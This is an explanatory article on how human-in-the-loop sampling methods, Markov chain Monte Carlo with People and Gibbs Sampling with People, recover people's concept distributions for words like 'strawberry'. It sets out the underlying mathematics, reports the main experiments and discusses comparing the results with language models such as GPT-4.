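# Human-in-the-loop sampling as a reference for what models have learned about human concepts

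## What does it mean for a model to share a human concept?

Human-in-the-loop sampling is a family of experimental methods from cognitive science for finding out what people take a word to mean. A computer shows someone a stimulus, such as a colour patch, a face or a short recording. The person picks or adjusts it to fit a word, and the computer uses the response to choose the next stimulus. After many such steps, the stimuli cluster around what the person, or a group of people, has in mind for the word. Researchers now also compare the results with AI models, which use the same words but learned them from data.

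Most people would associate the word "strawberry" with a vivid red, many with a pinkish red, and a few might accept the pale green of an unripe fruit. A language model can learn such associations too, because the web pages it is trained on contain colour codes alongside ordinary prose. *Large Language Models estimate fine-grained human color-concept associations* (Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss, 2024) compared GPT-4's associations with those of American undergraduates. The students had used a slider to rate how strongly each of 71 colours went with each of 70 words, and GPT-4 rated the same pairs with a number between 0 and 1. The model's ratings correlated with the students' average ratings at .90 for "apple" and .61 for "strawberry", where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. The model evidently has part of the human concept, but a single correlation doesn't show which part.

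### A concept as a distribution

A stimulus space is the set of all stimuli an experiment could show, each with a value on every adjustable dimension. A common choice for colour is HSL, in which hue runs around the colour wheel from 0 to 360 degrees, saturation runs from grey (0) to vivid (100), and lightness runs from black (0) to white (100). A strawberry red might have a hue near 355, a saturation near 80 and a lightness near 45.

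Some points in the space belong to "strawberry" more strongly than others. Write f(x) for the strength with which stimulus x belongs to concept c; any number will do as long as it isn't negative. Dividing each strength by the total over the whole space gives the concept distribution:

p(x|c) = f(x) / Σ f(x′)

Suppose the space held only three colours, and someone's strengths were 6 for red, 3 for pink and 1 for green. Dividing each by the total of 10 gives a concept distribution of .6, .3 and .1. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) defines the colour of a strawberry this way over the full HSL space, for both people and GPT-4. A model then shares a concept to the degree that its p(x|c) resembles the human one.

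The mode of the distribution is the stimulus with the highest probability, such as the best example of a strawberry colour. The spread is how far the probability extends beyond the mode. Two agents can have the same mode but very different spreads. For example, a model and a gardener might both have the same red as their mode, but the model might give almost no probability to other colours that the gardener would accept for a strawberry.

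Mukherjee and colleagues measure spread with entropy, which is zero when one colour has all the probability and highest when every colour is equally likely. The three-colour example has an entropy of about 1.30 bits, and the maximum for three colours is 1.58. GPT-4 matched people better on words with peaked, low-entropy distributions, and people also agreed more with one another on those words. Once the researchers accounted for peakedness, whether a word was concrete or abstract made no detectable difference.

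Spread is easy to misread, though. A group's distribution can be wide because each member's concept is vague, or because half the members have a firm idea of red and the other half a firm idea of pink, and p(x|c) for the group looks the same either way. Spread also depends on how the space is laid out. In HSL, every colour with lightness 0 is the same black, so a concept that includes black covers some 36,000 identical-looking codes with different hues and saturations. In *Gibbs Sampling with People*, Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020) sampled colours for eight words, including "strawberry", but plotted the hues for only four, because the other words drew many samples so dark or so light that hue meant little.

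### Why not just ask?

A definition such as "a red fruit" may be a fine answer, but it tells us almost nothing about p(x|c). Asking for one colour code tells us more, but at best it yields the mode. A deeper problem is that the same use of a word can fit several different concepts. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word may mean rabbit, undetached rabbit part, or a stage in a rabbit's life, and everything the linguist can observe fits all three. The paper also describes an image classifier that had learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves, so it often labelled pictures correctly despite having learned the wrong concept.

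Collecting ratings on a fixed set of stimuli gets closer, since it covers many points and not just the best one. This works well for a small space, but the number of possible stimuli grows quickly with the number of dimensions. HSL has about 3.7 million whole-number color codes, and one person spending five seconds on each would need seven months without a break to rate them all for a single word. Harrison and colleagues used ten dimensions to describe faces. Ten levels on each dimension would make 10 billion stimuli, which would take nearly 1,600 years to rate at the same pace.

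So the researcher has to choose which stimuli to show, and may leave out important ones. The 71 colours in the GPT-4 comparison began as an evenly spaced grid of 58. The grid left out the more typical yellows, so its designers added 13 lighter colours to include them. They could notice the gap because people know roughly where yellow is, but in a less familiar space they would probably have missed it.

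In *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010) had eight participants steer chains of stick-figure animals towards "giraffe", "horse", "cat" and "dog". The figures varied along nine dimensions, such as neck length and tail angle. The samples for each animal filled only 0.002% to 0.006% of the space of possible figures, so someone showing figures at random would need about 17,000 to 50,000 of them, on average, to hit one such region once. An earlier study with a fixed design had narrowed the ranges to where figures looked more like animals, but only 0.4% of the samples from the chains fell inside those ranges, so the study had mostly tested the wrong part of the space.

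To test whether the chains produced better animals, Sanborn and colleagues asked 80 new people to choose between the average figure from the chains and the average figure from a task that used the narrow ranges. The chains' average got 99% of the votes for giraffes, 73% for horses and 69% for dogs, but only 25% for cats. Part of the difference between the methods may come from the question asked, since people in the narrow-range task sorted figures into four animals rather than picking the better example of one animal.

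Another weakness of ratings is that a question like "how good an example is this of a happy face?" is hard to answer, as Hsu, Martin and colleagues (2019) point out in *Identifying category representations for complex stimuli using discrete Markov chain Monte Carlo with people*. Choosing the better example from two faces is much easier. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of stimuli, so 71 colours make 2,485 pairs and the whole of HSL makes nearly 7 trillion.

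Fixed sets are still useful. Harrison and colleagues had 280 people rate 4,000 randomly chosen colours to get an independent benchmark for their chains, which is feasible in three dimensions. A fixed set also lets people and a model judge identical stimuli, but it can't show whether they agree on the rest of the space. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) warn in *Getting aligned on representational alignment* that the measured match between two systems can depend dramatically on the stimuli. They add that everyday images may overstate the match because features that usually occur together, like the wolf and the snow, hide which one a system is using. *Aligned Machine* (2026) argues that static datasets of similarity judgements, in which people report how alike two items are, fail to reveal whether a model's representations of meaning match human ones.

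### Sampling with a chain

Sampling removes the need to choose a fixed set of stimuli. Sampling from p(x|c) means drawing each stimulus in proportion to its probability. With the three colours above, about 600 of 1,000 samples would be red, 300 pink and 100 green. Researchers don't have to draw colours that are irrelevant to strawberries, and they can use the samples to estimate the mode, spread and other properties of the distribution.

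Drawing samples seems to require already knowing p(x|c). Markov chain Monte Carlo, a technique physicists introduced in the 1950s, avoids this problem. A Markov chain is a sequence of states in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Here the states are stimuli, and the rule for moving between them is chosen so that, in the long run, the chain visits each stimulus in proportion to its probability.

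With the three colours, the computer picks one of the other two at random at each step and proposes to move there. If the proposed colour is at least as strong as the current one, the chain moves. If it is weaker, the chain moves with a probability equal to the proposed colour's strength divided by the current one's, and otherwise stays where it is. From red (strength 6), the computer proposes pink (strength 3) half the time and accepts half of those proposals, so the chain moves to pink with probability 1/4. From pink, it proposes red half the time and always accepts, so the chain moves to red with probability 1/2.

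Suppose 100 of these chains run side by side, with 60 on red, 30 on pink and 10 on green. In the next step, on average, 15 move from red to pink (a quarter of 60) and 15 move from pink to red (half of 30). Five move each way between red and green, and 5 each way between pink and green. Individual chains keep moving, but the expected totals stay at 60, 30 and 10. A distribution that the rule leaves unchanged is a stationary distribution of the chain. Here the moves also cancel between each pair of colors, which is called detailed balance. It means that for any two states, the probability of being at the first and moving to the second equals the probability of being at the second and moving to the first.

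Detailed balance guarantees that the distribution is stationary, but a distribution can be stationary without it. The totals would also stay the same if equal numbers moved from red to pink, from pink to green, and from green back to red. Detailed balance also doesn't ensure that a chain ever reaches the right proportions. For that, the chain must be able to get from any state to any other, without being locked into a fixed cycle. If the computer never proposed leaving red, a chain that started on red would stay there, and every sample would show strawberries as red.

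When those conditions hold, the starting point stops mattering. Here is what happens if all 100 chains begin on green, the worst of the three colours:

| Step | Red | Pink | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 58.3 | 29.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 59.7 | 30.6 | 9.7 |
| Stationary | 60 | 30 | 10 |

A chain's early states still reflect where it started, so researchers discard them as burn-in. Three steps are enough for three colours, but real spaces take longer, and nobody knows beforehand how long. Sanborn and colleagues looked at when their animal chains seemed to have settled and dropped the first 250 trials of each. Harrison and colleagues dropped the first 6 of 30 in some of their colour analyses. A common check is to start several chains in different places and compare the variation between chains with the variation within them. If the chains still occupy different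 regions, they haven't converged.

However, successive states resemble each other, so a long chain may carry no more information than a small number of independent samples, as the cognitive-science encyclopedia OECS notes. In the example, a chain on red stays there two times out of three, so five reds in a row do not count as five independent samples.

The rule can be used with people because it needs only the ratio between two strengths. The total over the whole space, which would be needed to calculate p(x|c) itself, cancels out of that ratio. People can't state the probability of a given pink under "strawberry", but they can say which of two colours looks more like a strawberry. Under certain assumptions about how people choose, their answers can replace the computer's decision to move.

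Two algorithms of this kind recur in the experiments with people. Metropolis–Hastings proposes a random variation on the current stimulus, such as a slightly pinker red, and accepts or rejects it with a probability that depends on how the two compare under p(x|c). Gibbs sampling changes one dimension at a time. For a color, it draws a new hue from those that suit the concept at the current saturation and lightness, does the same for saturation and then lightness, and repeats the cycle. Unlike Metropolis–Hastings, it accepts every draw.

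### Checking a model and changing it

Suppose the chains have given us a good estimate of the human distribution for "strawberry". We can use it to check a model, or to align the model by changing it until it fits. Muttenthaler and colleagues similarly distinguish between measuring the match between two systems, which typically changes neither, and increasing it, which changes at least one.

Checking whether a model shares a human concept requires a comparison with people and a standard for a good score. Mukherjee and colleagues set that standard by repeatedly splitting their participants into two random halves and correlating the halves with each other. The average correlation over the 70 words was .93, while GPT-4's average was .67, so GPT-4 matched people much less closely than one group of people matched another. This finding doesn't depend on whether the model ought to resemble people.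 The difference may be a defect, harmless, or in some cases even an advantage.

Rane and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment* that people and machines cannot agree on values before they share the concepts in which those values are expressed. One of their examples is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian, which they attribute to the system having no concept of someone crossing the road away from a crosswalk. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and Ho (2023) argue formally that machines that infer what people want from what they do will make systematic mistakes about values if they ignore differences in concepts. A machine might, for example, watch someone picking strawberries who passes over the pale ones because to her they aren't strawberries yet. If the machine counts them as strawberries and assumes she does too, it will conclude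 that she doesn't much like strawberries.

The reason doesn't apply to every task. Rane and colleagues mention AlphaGo, the Go program that beat one of the world's best players with a move he said no human would have made, and allow that such departures may be what we want from a machine meant for discovery. Muttenthaler and colleagues report that a closer match to human representations does not always improve performance. The Schloss Lab's *New Publication* (2026) announces an extended version of the GPT-4 colour study, in which people had to interpret the colours in charts. Palettes built from GPT-4's ratings were in some cases easier to interpret than palettes built from human ratings. It isn't clear that bringing GPT-4's ratings closer to the human ones would have helped those readers.

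If the human samples are inaccurate, a check against them gives a wrong grade, which someone can correct later with better data, whereas training on them puts the error into the model. Even accurate samples can be a poor training target. When Harrison and colleagues had Americans steer faces towards "trustworthy", the resulting faces reflected a stereotype, and the researchers caution against treating them as evidence of who can be trusted. Checking whether a model has learned the same stereotype is useful, but that doesn't justify training the model on it.

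## How can choices between two stimuli sample a person's concept?

In ordinary Markov chain Monte Carlo, the computer both proposes a change to the current state and decides whether to make it. In MCMCP, the procedure Sanborn and Griffiths described in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (2007), the computer proposes the change and a participant decides.

Suppose the chain is at a dull orange. The computer shifts the hue, saturation and lightness by small random amounts to get a new colour. It then shows both colours in random positions, without marking which is new. The participant picks the colour that better fits "strawberry", and her pick becomes the current colour for the next trial. If she picks the old colour, it counts as a sample again.

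### From Luce's rule to Barker's

Someone who sees the same two colours again and again won't always pick the same one. Luce's choice rule, from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, is a long-standing model of how often they will pick each. If the current stimulus x has strength f(x) and the proposed stimulus x* has strength f(x*), then

P(choose x*) = f(x*) / (f(x*) + f(x))

If a red has a strength of 0.6 and the dull orange has a strength of 0.2, the participant picks the red with probability 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75% of the time. According to Sanborn and colleagues, the rule fits people's choices between two stimuli well but doesn't seem to extend to larger sets of options, which is a good reason to show only two.

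In 1965 A. A. Barker published a paper on simulating a plasma of protons and electrons, and the rule for accepting a proposed state that now bears his name has the same form:

a(x*; x) = p(x*) / (p(x*) + p(x))

Barker's rule differs from Luce's only in using probabilities instead of strengths. Both rules depend only on the ratio of the two values, so they give the same number. A participant who follows Luce's rule is therefore carrying out Barker's rule for p(x|c) without knowing p(x|c).

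It remains to show that Barker's rule leaves p(x|c) unchanged. Write q(x*|x) for the probability that the computer proposes x* when the chain is at x. Detailed balance requires that

p(x) · q(x*|x) · a(x*; x) = p(x*) · q(x|x*) · a(x; x*)

If the proposals are symmetric, meaning that the computer proposes x* from x as often as x from x*, the two q terms cancel. Substituting Barker's rule then turns both sides into p(x)p(x*) / (p(x*) + p(x)). So p(x|c) is a stationary distribution of the chain, and the chain will settle into it as long as it can reach every stimulus.

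We can check this with the three-colour example, using 100 chains with 60 on red, 30 on pink and 10 on green. From red, the computer proposes pink half the time and participants pick it one time in three, so 10 of the 60 chains move to pink. From pink, it proposes red half the time and participants pick it two times in three, so 10 of the 30 chains move back to red. The totals stay the same. They also stayed the same under the rule that always accepts a stronger colour, but that rule moved 15 chains each way. Chains run by people are slower because people sometimes reject a stronger colour.

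People couldn't use the faster rule anyway. A participant comparing red with pink would have to pick red either every time or half the time, depending on which colour was the current one, and she can't tell from the screen which one that is.

Here are five trials of one possible chain for "strawberry":

| Trial | Current colour | Proposed colour | Chance of picking the proposal | Pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
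| 1 | dull orange (0.2) | red (0.6) | 75% | red |
| 2 | red (0.6) | pinkish red (0.4) | 40% | red |
| 3 | red (0.6) | purple (0.1) | 14% | red |
| 4 | red (0.6) | pink (0.3) | 33% | pink |
| 5 | pink (0.3) | deep red (0.5) | 63% | deep red |

On trial 4 the participant picks the weaker colour. The researcher should not correct this choice as an error, because if the participant always picked the stronger colour, the chain would never leave its best red and pink would appear too rarely in the samples.

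Keeping proposals symmetric takes some care. Suppose the computer proposed red from pink twice as often as pink from red. A chain moving between just those two colours would then spend four times as long on red as on pink, although red is only twice as strong. The edges of the space can also make proposals asymmetric, because a computer that redraws every proposal outside the limits will favour some directions over others. Sanborn and colleagues had the computer reject such proposals automatically and count the current stimulus again. Harrison and colleagues instead made each colour scale wrap round. That suits hue, which is a circle, but it also lets the computer propose a nearly black colour from a nearly white one.

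Photographs have no parameters to adjust, so Hsu and colleagues linked each one to a set of similar photographs and let the chain move along the links. They used an algorithm that gives every photograph nearly the same number of links, all of which run both ways. Linking each photograph to its six closest matches would not guarantee two-way links, since A can be among B's closest six without B being among A's.

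The derivation does not require a human to make the choice. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) applies the method to vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The model picks one of two images, and its choice determines whether the chain moves. This assumes that the model's choices follow the same ratio.

### Which one comes from the category?

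Sanborn and Griffiths didn't simply assume Luce's rule. They derived it from a task in which someone sees two objects, learns that one of them comes from a category, and has to say which. Let g(x) be the probability of seeing object x if it doesn't come from the category. If neither object is favoured in advance, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the first object is the category member:

p(x₁|c) g(x₂) / [p(x₁|c) g(x₂) + p(x₂|c) g(x₁)]

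If both objects are equally common outside the category, the g terms cancel, leaving Barker's ratio. With 0.6 for red and 0.2 for orange, the participant should be 75% sure that red is the strawberry colour. But if she thinks reds are twice as common as oranges among things that aren't strawberries, red is weaker evidence of a strawberry, and she should be only 60% sure. Sanborn and Griffiths argue that g will be roughly equal for two stimuli that differ only a little, so the assumption is safest when the computer proposes small changes.

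Someone who is 75% sure that the answer is red will be right most often if she chooses red every time, which makes her right 75% of the time. The derivation assumes that she instead chooses red on only 75% of trials, a habit called probability matching, which would make her right 62.5% of the time. Psychologists have often observed people doing this. Harrison and colleagues object that a convincing account should explain why people would choose so inefficiently, and they derive the same ratio by assuming that people always pick what looks best to them but have noisy impressions.

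Motivated participants can also be more consistent than matching implies. To allow for this, Sanborn and Griffiths raise each strength to a power γ. People match when γ = 1, but when γ = 2 they choose red over orange 90% of the time, because 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.04) = 0.90. The chain settles into a distribution proportional to p(x|c) raised to the power γ. With γ = 2, the probabilities of the three strawberry colours change from .60, .30 and .10 to about .78, .20 and .02.

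The colours keep the same ranking, but the concept looks narrower than it is. Researchers who don't know γ can therefore trust the mode of the samples more than their spread. Even with identical concepts, a person and a model would produce different spreads if one of them chose more consistently.

The question "which one comes from the category?" has no sensible answer if both colours look like strawberries, or if neither does. Sanborn and colleagues argue that asking which is the better example, or which is more likely to have come from the category, should lead to the same ratio. All three wordings worked when they tested them on categories they had taught to participants. Harrison and colleagues tried similar variations with 190 people sampling colours and saw no systematic effect.

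### Giraffes, horses, cats and dogs

Sanborn and Griffiths first demonstrated MCMCP on everyday categories with a single participant, who chose between stick-figure animals. A larger experiment by Sanborn and colleagues took each participant 5 to 7.5 hours. Each animal had its own session of 999 choices, split between three chains that started from widely separated figures. The figures rotated slowly so that no single viewpoint would affect the answers. On each trial the participant answered a question such as "Which animal is the giraffe?", and the computer then varied every dimension of the chosen figure, typically by about 7% of that dimension's range. Including automatic rejections, a session produced 1,553 samples on average. Dallinger's online demonstration, *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, re-creates the task.

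The average figures tended to look like the right animals. Neck length and neck angle set the giraffes apart, horses had the longest heads, and cats had the longest tails and the shortest heads.

The samples also show how much the categories overlap, which average figures can't. For each participant and animal, the researchers fitted a region meant to hold 95% of the samples and counted how many samples of the other animals fell inside it. The cat regions took in 14% of the dog samples, but the dog regions took in only 4% of the cat samples. So people would have accepted quite a few of the dog figures as cats, but few of the cat figures as dogs.

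The researchers also used the samples to predict how the same people would sort new figures into the four animals. The predictions were right on 32% of trials, compared with 25% for guessing. This is a weak result, but the test was hard because the new figures came from a narrow range that contained hardly any of the samples, so the chains provided very little information about them.

### Is an apple one thing or many?

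Sanborn and colleagues then used fruit to test whether MCMCP could help with an old dispute about how people store categories. According to prototype theory, people store a single typical apple and judge other things by their similarity to it. According to exemplar theory, they store the apples they have come across and compare new things with all of them. A prototype gives a distribution with one peak, while exemplars can give several, such as one for red apples and another for green ones. But exemplars that are much alike can also give a single peak, so only a finding of several peaks would favour one theory over the other.

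Eight new participants chose between coloured shapes on a drawn dinner plate, each topped with a green sprig. Three dimensions controlled the shape and three the colour. Participants made 2,001 choices each for apples, oranges and grapes, again with three chains per category. A chain that takes only small steps can easily get stuck, because a shape with a colour between those of a red apple and a green one may not look like an apple. The computer therefore made small changes 80% of the time, jumped to a random shape 10% of the time and jumped to a random colour 10% of the time.

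The number of peaks can also depend on how the researcher lays out the dimensions, but both theories are about similarity as people perceive it. So before the sampling, each participant picked the five shapes most similar to each of 90 fruit-like shapes. The researchers trained a small neural network on these judgements to place similar fruit close together, then looked for peaks in the resulting map.

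The samples formed separate clusters, as the exemplar theory predicts. But participants had accepted only 2.5% to 15% of the proposals, and the chains had not converged, since not every chain had visited every cluster. In simulations, three unconverged chains could produce a similar number of clusters from a category with a single peak. The experiment therefore didn't settle the dispute, even with about 6,000 choices from each person.

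### Do the pairs need to depend on earlier choices?

Psychologists already used a method called reverse correlation to picture a mental category from choices between two images. The researcher lays different patterns of random noise over a face, so one version may seem to smile slightly and another to frown. In *Compassion in Mexico and the United States*, Mexican and US participants saw 300 pairs of such faces and picked the more compassionate-looking face in each pair. The researchers then averaged the noise patterns each person had picked.

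In such a study, all the pairs are fixed before anyone makes a choice, so the last pair is as random as the first, however clear a participant's earlier answers were. In MCMCP, each answer affects the next pair, so later pairs come increasingly from the part of the space that fits the word.

Martin, Griffiths and Sanborn compared MCMCP with reverse correlation in 2012, using happy and sad faces. As Hsu and colleagues describe it, the chains moved through a space of "eigenfaces", which are patterns of light and dark extracted from small greyscale portrait photographs of 64 people showing various emotions. Mixing these patterns in different amounts produces new faces. MCMCP needed fewer trials than reverse correlation to reach average faces that represented the two emotions well.

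This is good evidence that adaptive pairs save effort. But an average face reflects only the centre of a distribution, so the comparison does not show whether the chains also captured the range of faces that people would call happy.

The stimulus space seems to have limited the results too. Hsu and colleagues ran their own chains over 1,271 photographs from the same collection and asked 40 new people to rate the average faces from both experiments on a scale from 1 (very sad) to 9 (very happy). The "happy" averages made from whole photographs scored about 1.2 to 1.6 points higher than those made from eigenfaces, perhaps because the photographs covered more kinds of faces. The "sad" averages did not differ consistently.

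But a higher happiness score doesn't necessarily mean a better sample. If people's idea of a happy face includes mild smiles, a chain that works properly should visit them, which will lower its average score. Hsu and colleagues saw the ratings drift up and down along the chains and took this as a sign that the chains were exploring the category, not just moving toward the broadest grin.

### One bit at a time

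A choice between two stimuli provides at most one bit of information. Identifying one of the 3.7 million HSL colours would take about 22 choices, even if each one ruled out half of the remaining colours. MCMCP's choices are much less efficient than that, and a concept distribution involves far more than one colour. Harrison and colleagues point out that asking ten people at each step doesn't remove the limit, since their votes still decide only whether the chain moves.

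The researcher also has to decide how far the proposals should typically be from the current stimulus. If they are too close, the two stimuli look almost the same, so the participant chooses almost at random and the chain moves slowly. If they are too far away, most proposals are so poor that the participant rejects them, and the chain rarely moves. Any symmetric proposals that let the chain reach the whole space will give the same distribution if the chain runs long enough, but participants can only make a limited number of choices.

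Sanborn and colleagues ran pilot studies to find a width at which people would accept 20% to 40% of proposals, a rate that works well for bell-shaped distributions. In the animal experiment, people accepted 14% to 31%. In the fruit experiment, the small steps were again 7% of each range, but people accepted far fewer proposals, and the researchers concluded that the proposals may have been too wide. A width that suits one set of stimuli can evidently be wrong for another. But narrowing the proposals for the fruit would have made it even harder to get from red apples to green ones.

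Harrison and colleagues found the same trade-off with colours. Their main experiment used proposals with a standard deviation of 30 on the HSL scales, and they tested five widths from 10 to 50 with another 153 participants. At the narrowest width, chains could refine a colour that was already close to the right one, but many were still not close after 30 steps. Chains with wide proposals moved quickly through the space but couldn't make fine adjustments. The overall quality of the samples differed little between the five widths, so better tuning would probably not have helped much.

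Because chains progress slowly, researchers often divide one among several people. Hsu and colleagues had each participant make 100 choices and then passed the last face to the next person, so ten people produced a chain of 1,000 trials. The samples then describe a group, so to sample one person's concept, a researcher has to get all the choices from that person. *Recovering individual mental representations of facial affect* describes the standard procedure as impractical for this purpose because it converges too slowly.

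## What changes when people move a slider instead?

In GSP, a participant chooses from a range of stimuli at each step instead of from two. Harrison and colleagues, who introduced the method, gave people a slider that changes one dimension of the stimulus and holds the others fixed. Each person moves the slider until the stimulus best fits the word, and the next person adjusts a different dimension of the result.

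### One dimension at a time

A chain for "strawberry" might begin at a greyish blue that the computer has picked at random. The first participant's slider controls hue. The colour on her screen changes as she moves it, and she stops at a dusty pink, the best strawberry colour she can find at that saturation and lightness. The second participant sets the saturation of the dusty pink, the third sets the lightness, and the fourth returns to hue:

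| Step | Slider | Hue | Saturation | Lightness | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 210 | 40 | 70 | greyish blue |
| 1 | hue | 350 | 40 | 70 | dusty pink |
| 2 | saturation | 350 | 85 | 70 | bright pink |
| 3 | lightness | 350 | 85 | 45 | crimson |
| 4 | hue | 5 | 85 | 45 | warmer red |

The fourth participant has good reason to change the hue again. The first participant chose it when the colour was pale and dull, and a different hue may look better now that the colour is darker and more vivid.

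A slider with 360 hues can provide up to about 8.5 bits of information per response, and a slider for saturation or lightness up to about 6.7, compared with one bit for a choice between two colours. People don't place sliders precisely enough to reach those limits, but one response can still move a chain from blue to pink. Sliders also replace proposals, so the researcher no longer has to decide how far a proposal should be from the current stimulus.

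The procedure imitates Gibbs sampling, which redraws each dimension from its conditional distribution, given the current values of the others. Suppose there are only two hues and two levels of lightness, and 100 chains already match the concept distribution p(x|c), with 60 on deep red, 5 on deep green, 20 on pale red and 15 on pale green. Gibbs sampling then redraws every chain's hue. Each of the 35 pale chains becomes red with probability 20/35 and green with probability 15/35, so on average 20 are red and 15 are green, as before. The 65 deep chains likewise still average 60 red and 5 green. Redrawing the lightness also leaves the average counts unchanged, so p(x|c) is a stationary distribution.

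A chain can still get stuck when a concept has separate peaks. To get from deep red to pale green, it has to pass through pale red or deep green. If nobody accepted either as a strawberry colour, no chain would cross, and each would show only the peak it reached first. MCMCP can change all the dimensions in one step, but only if the computer happens to propose the right jump.

### Noisy impressions

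GSP samples from a distribution only if people's responses vary in the right proportions. If everyone placed the slider on exactly the best hue, GSP would find one good strawberry colour and stay there. Harrison and colleagues explain the variation with a model from economics, in which people always choose the option that seems best to them, but how good each option seems is partly random.

Each slider position i has a utility, which is how well the stimulus there seems to fit the word:

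U_i = ℓ_i + n_i

The first part, ℓ_i, is fixed, and n_i is noise, which includes lapses of perception and judgement. In a chain that passes from person to person, the noise also includes differences between people, such as one person picturing strawberries as pinker than most people do.

The model assumes that the noise at each position is independent and follows a Gumbel (extreme-value) distribution, which resembles a bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The probability that the noise is below some value t is exp(−e^(−γt)), where a larger γ means less noise.

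Suppose the noise at position i happens to be ε. Position i then beats another position j if n_j is less than ℓ_i − ℓ_j + ε, which has probability exp(−e^(−γ(ℓ_i − ℓ_j + ε))). Because the noises are independent, we can multiply these probabilities over all the other positions. Averaging the product over the possible values of ε gives

P(choose i) = 1 / Σ_j e^(−γ(ℓ_i − ℓ_j)) = e^(γℓ_i) / Σ_j e^(γℓ_j)

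where the sum includes position i itself.

If we take ℓ to be the logarithm of p(x|c) for a word like "strawberry", then e^(γℓ) equals p(x|c)^γ. Participants choose each hue in proportion to p(x|c)^γ at the current saturation and lightness, and the chain settles into a distribution proportional to p(x|c)^γ over the whole space. When γ = 1, this is the concept distribution. Zhu and colleagues assume this case when they write that participants choose each value with its conditional probability.

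If a slider had only the three strawberry colours from the earlier examples, with probabilities of .6, .3 and .1, people with γ = 1 would choose them in those proportions. People with γ = ½ choose more noisily, with probabilities of about .47, .33 and .19, which makes the concept look vaguer than it is. As with MCMCP, a γ above 1 makes the concept look narrower.

The choice in MCMCP is equivalent to a slider with two positions, so the formula becomes p₁^γ / (p₁^γ + p₂^γ), which is Barker's rule when γ = 1. Sanborn and Griffiths had to assume that someone who is 75% sure of red deliberately picks it only 75% of the time. In the noisy-utility model, she picks whichever colour looks better on each trial, and orange looks better on a quarter of them because of noise. The model therefore justifies both MCMCP and the slider method without assuming probability matching.

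Using utilities also extends these methods to qualities that come in degrees. It makes little sense to ask which chord comes from the category when the quality is pleasantness, but a chord can still have a utility, ℓ. The chain visits chords in proportion to e^(γℓ), so with γ = 1 it visits a chord about 2.7 times as often as one whose utility is one unit lower. The samples show what people prefer and how strongly, but they don't mark a boundary between pleasant and unpleasant chords.

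Modeling a slider requires stronger assumptions than modeling a choice between two stimuli. Some other kinds of independent noise lead to exactly the same rule when there are two options, but only Gumbel noise does when there are three or more. Sanborn and colleagues had noted that Luce's rule, which has the same form, doesn't seem to extend to larger sets of options, and a hue slider offers 360. Harrison and colleagues point out that Gaussian noise has a similar shape to Gumbel noise, so the chain should still explore the good parts of the space, although the formula no longer holds with Gaussian noise.

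The assumption of independence is doubtful too, because someone who misjudges one pink will probably misjudge the pink next to it in the same way. The derivation also assumes that participants try every slider position, which few will do. The researchers expect this to do little harm, since people concentrate on the promising part of the slider and can guess what lies between the positions they try. These are plausible reasons to trust where the samples cluster, but weaker reasons to trust their exact spread.

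### Averaging several people

The computer can also collect several responses to the same slider and pass on a summary of them, which is called aggregation. If ten people set the hue of a strawberry, their errors partly cancel, so the average is usually closer than a single response to the hue that most of them prefer.

Aggregation therefore acts much like a larger γ. When responses form a bell curve, averaging ten of them divides the variance by ten. Raising the bell curve to the power of ten does the same, so averaging ten responses is like multiplying γ by ten. Raising the probabilities of red, pink and green to that power would change them from .6, .3 and .1 to about .999, .001 and almost zero. The chain would then be searching for the best strawberry colour, and most of the information about pink would be lost.

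An average can also be a slider position that nobody chose. If half the participants chose red for an apple and half chose green, the average hue would be yellow. Harrison and colleagues therefore also tried estimating a smooth curve from the responses and passing on its highest point. This avoids the yellow but still discards the less popular colour.

Aggregation still saves a lot of waiting when each set of stimuli takes a long time to generate, because ten people can use the same set. It is clearly useful for producing one good example of a concept, but it removes the variation that a researcher needs to measure how widely the concept extends.

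### Eight colour words

Harrison and colleagues compared MCMCP, GSP and aggregated GSP on the words "chocolate", "cloud", "eggshell", "grass", "lavender", "lemon", "strawberry" and "sunset". Each method ran five chains per word. Each chain started from a random colour and ran for 30 steps, which in GSP meant ten cycles through the three dimensions. The participants were 422 online workers who had passed tests of colour vision and colour vocabulary, and no one contributed to the same chain twice. MCMCP used 57 participants and GSP used 53. Aggregated GSP used 312 because it averaged ten responses at every step.

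Another 322 people then rated how well each colour matched its word, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very much). GSP reached good colours sooner than MCMCP, and its ratings plateaued higher. Aggregated GSP did better still. Many MCMCP samples bore little relation to their words.

Moving a slider takes longer than clicking one of two colours, so the researchers also compared the methods by the total time participants spent. GSP still beat MCMCP. Aggregated GSP was behind ordinary GSP at first, since it used ten people's time for each step, but later overtook it.

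Giving MCMCP the same tenfold aggregation, with 302 new participants, improved its ratings only a little. The researchers also averaged all the samples for each word from step 7 onwards, a common way to get a typical example from MCMCP. When they inspected the averages, they judged those for chocolate, eggshell and lavender to be still wrong.

These controls make it unlikely that GSP did better only because it used more of people's time or was the only method with aggregated responses. But besides using a slider, GSP also differs from MCMCP by changing one dimension at a time instead of all three at once. Harrison and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to judge differences along one dimension.

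There is also a mathematical reason to expect an advantage. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* notes that when a chain changes every dimension at once, the proposed steps have to shrink with the square root of the number of dimensions, or people will reject nearly all of them. With ten dimensions, each step can be only about a third as wide as with one. Researchers could measure how much the slider itself contributes by asking people to choose between two colours that differ in a single dimension, a condition the colour study didn't include.

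### Finding the peak or reproducing the spread?

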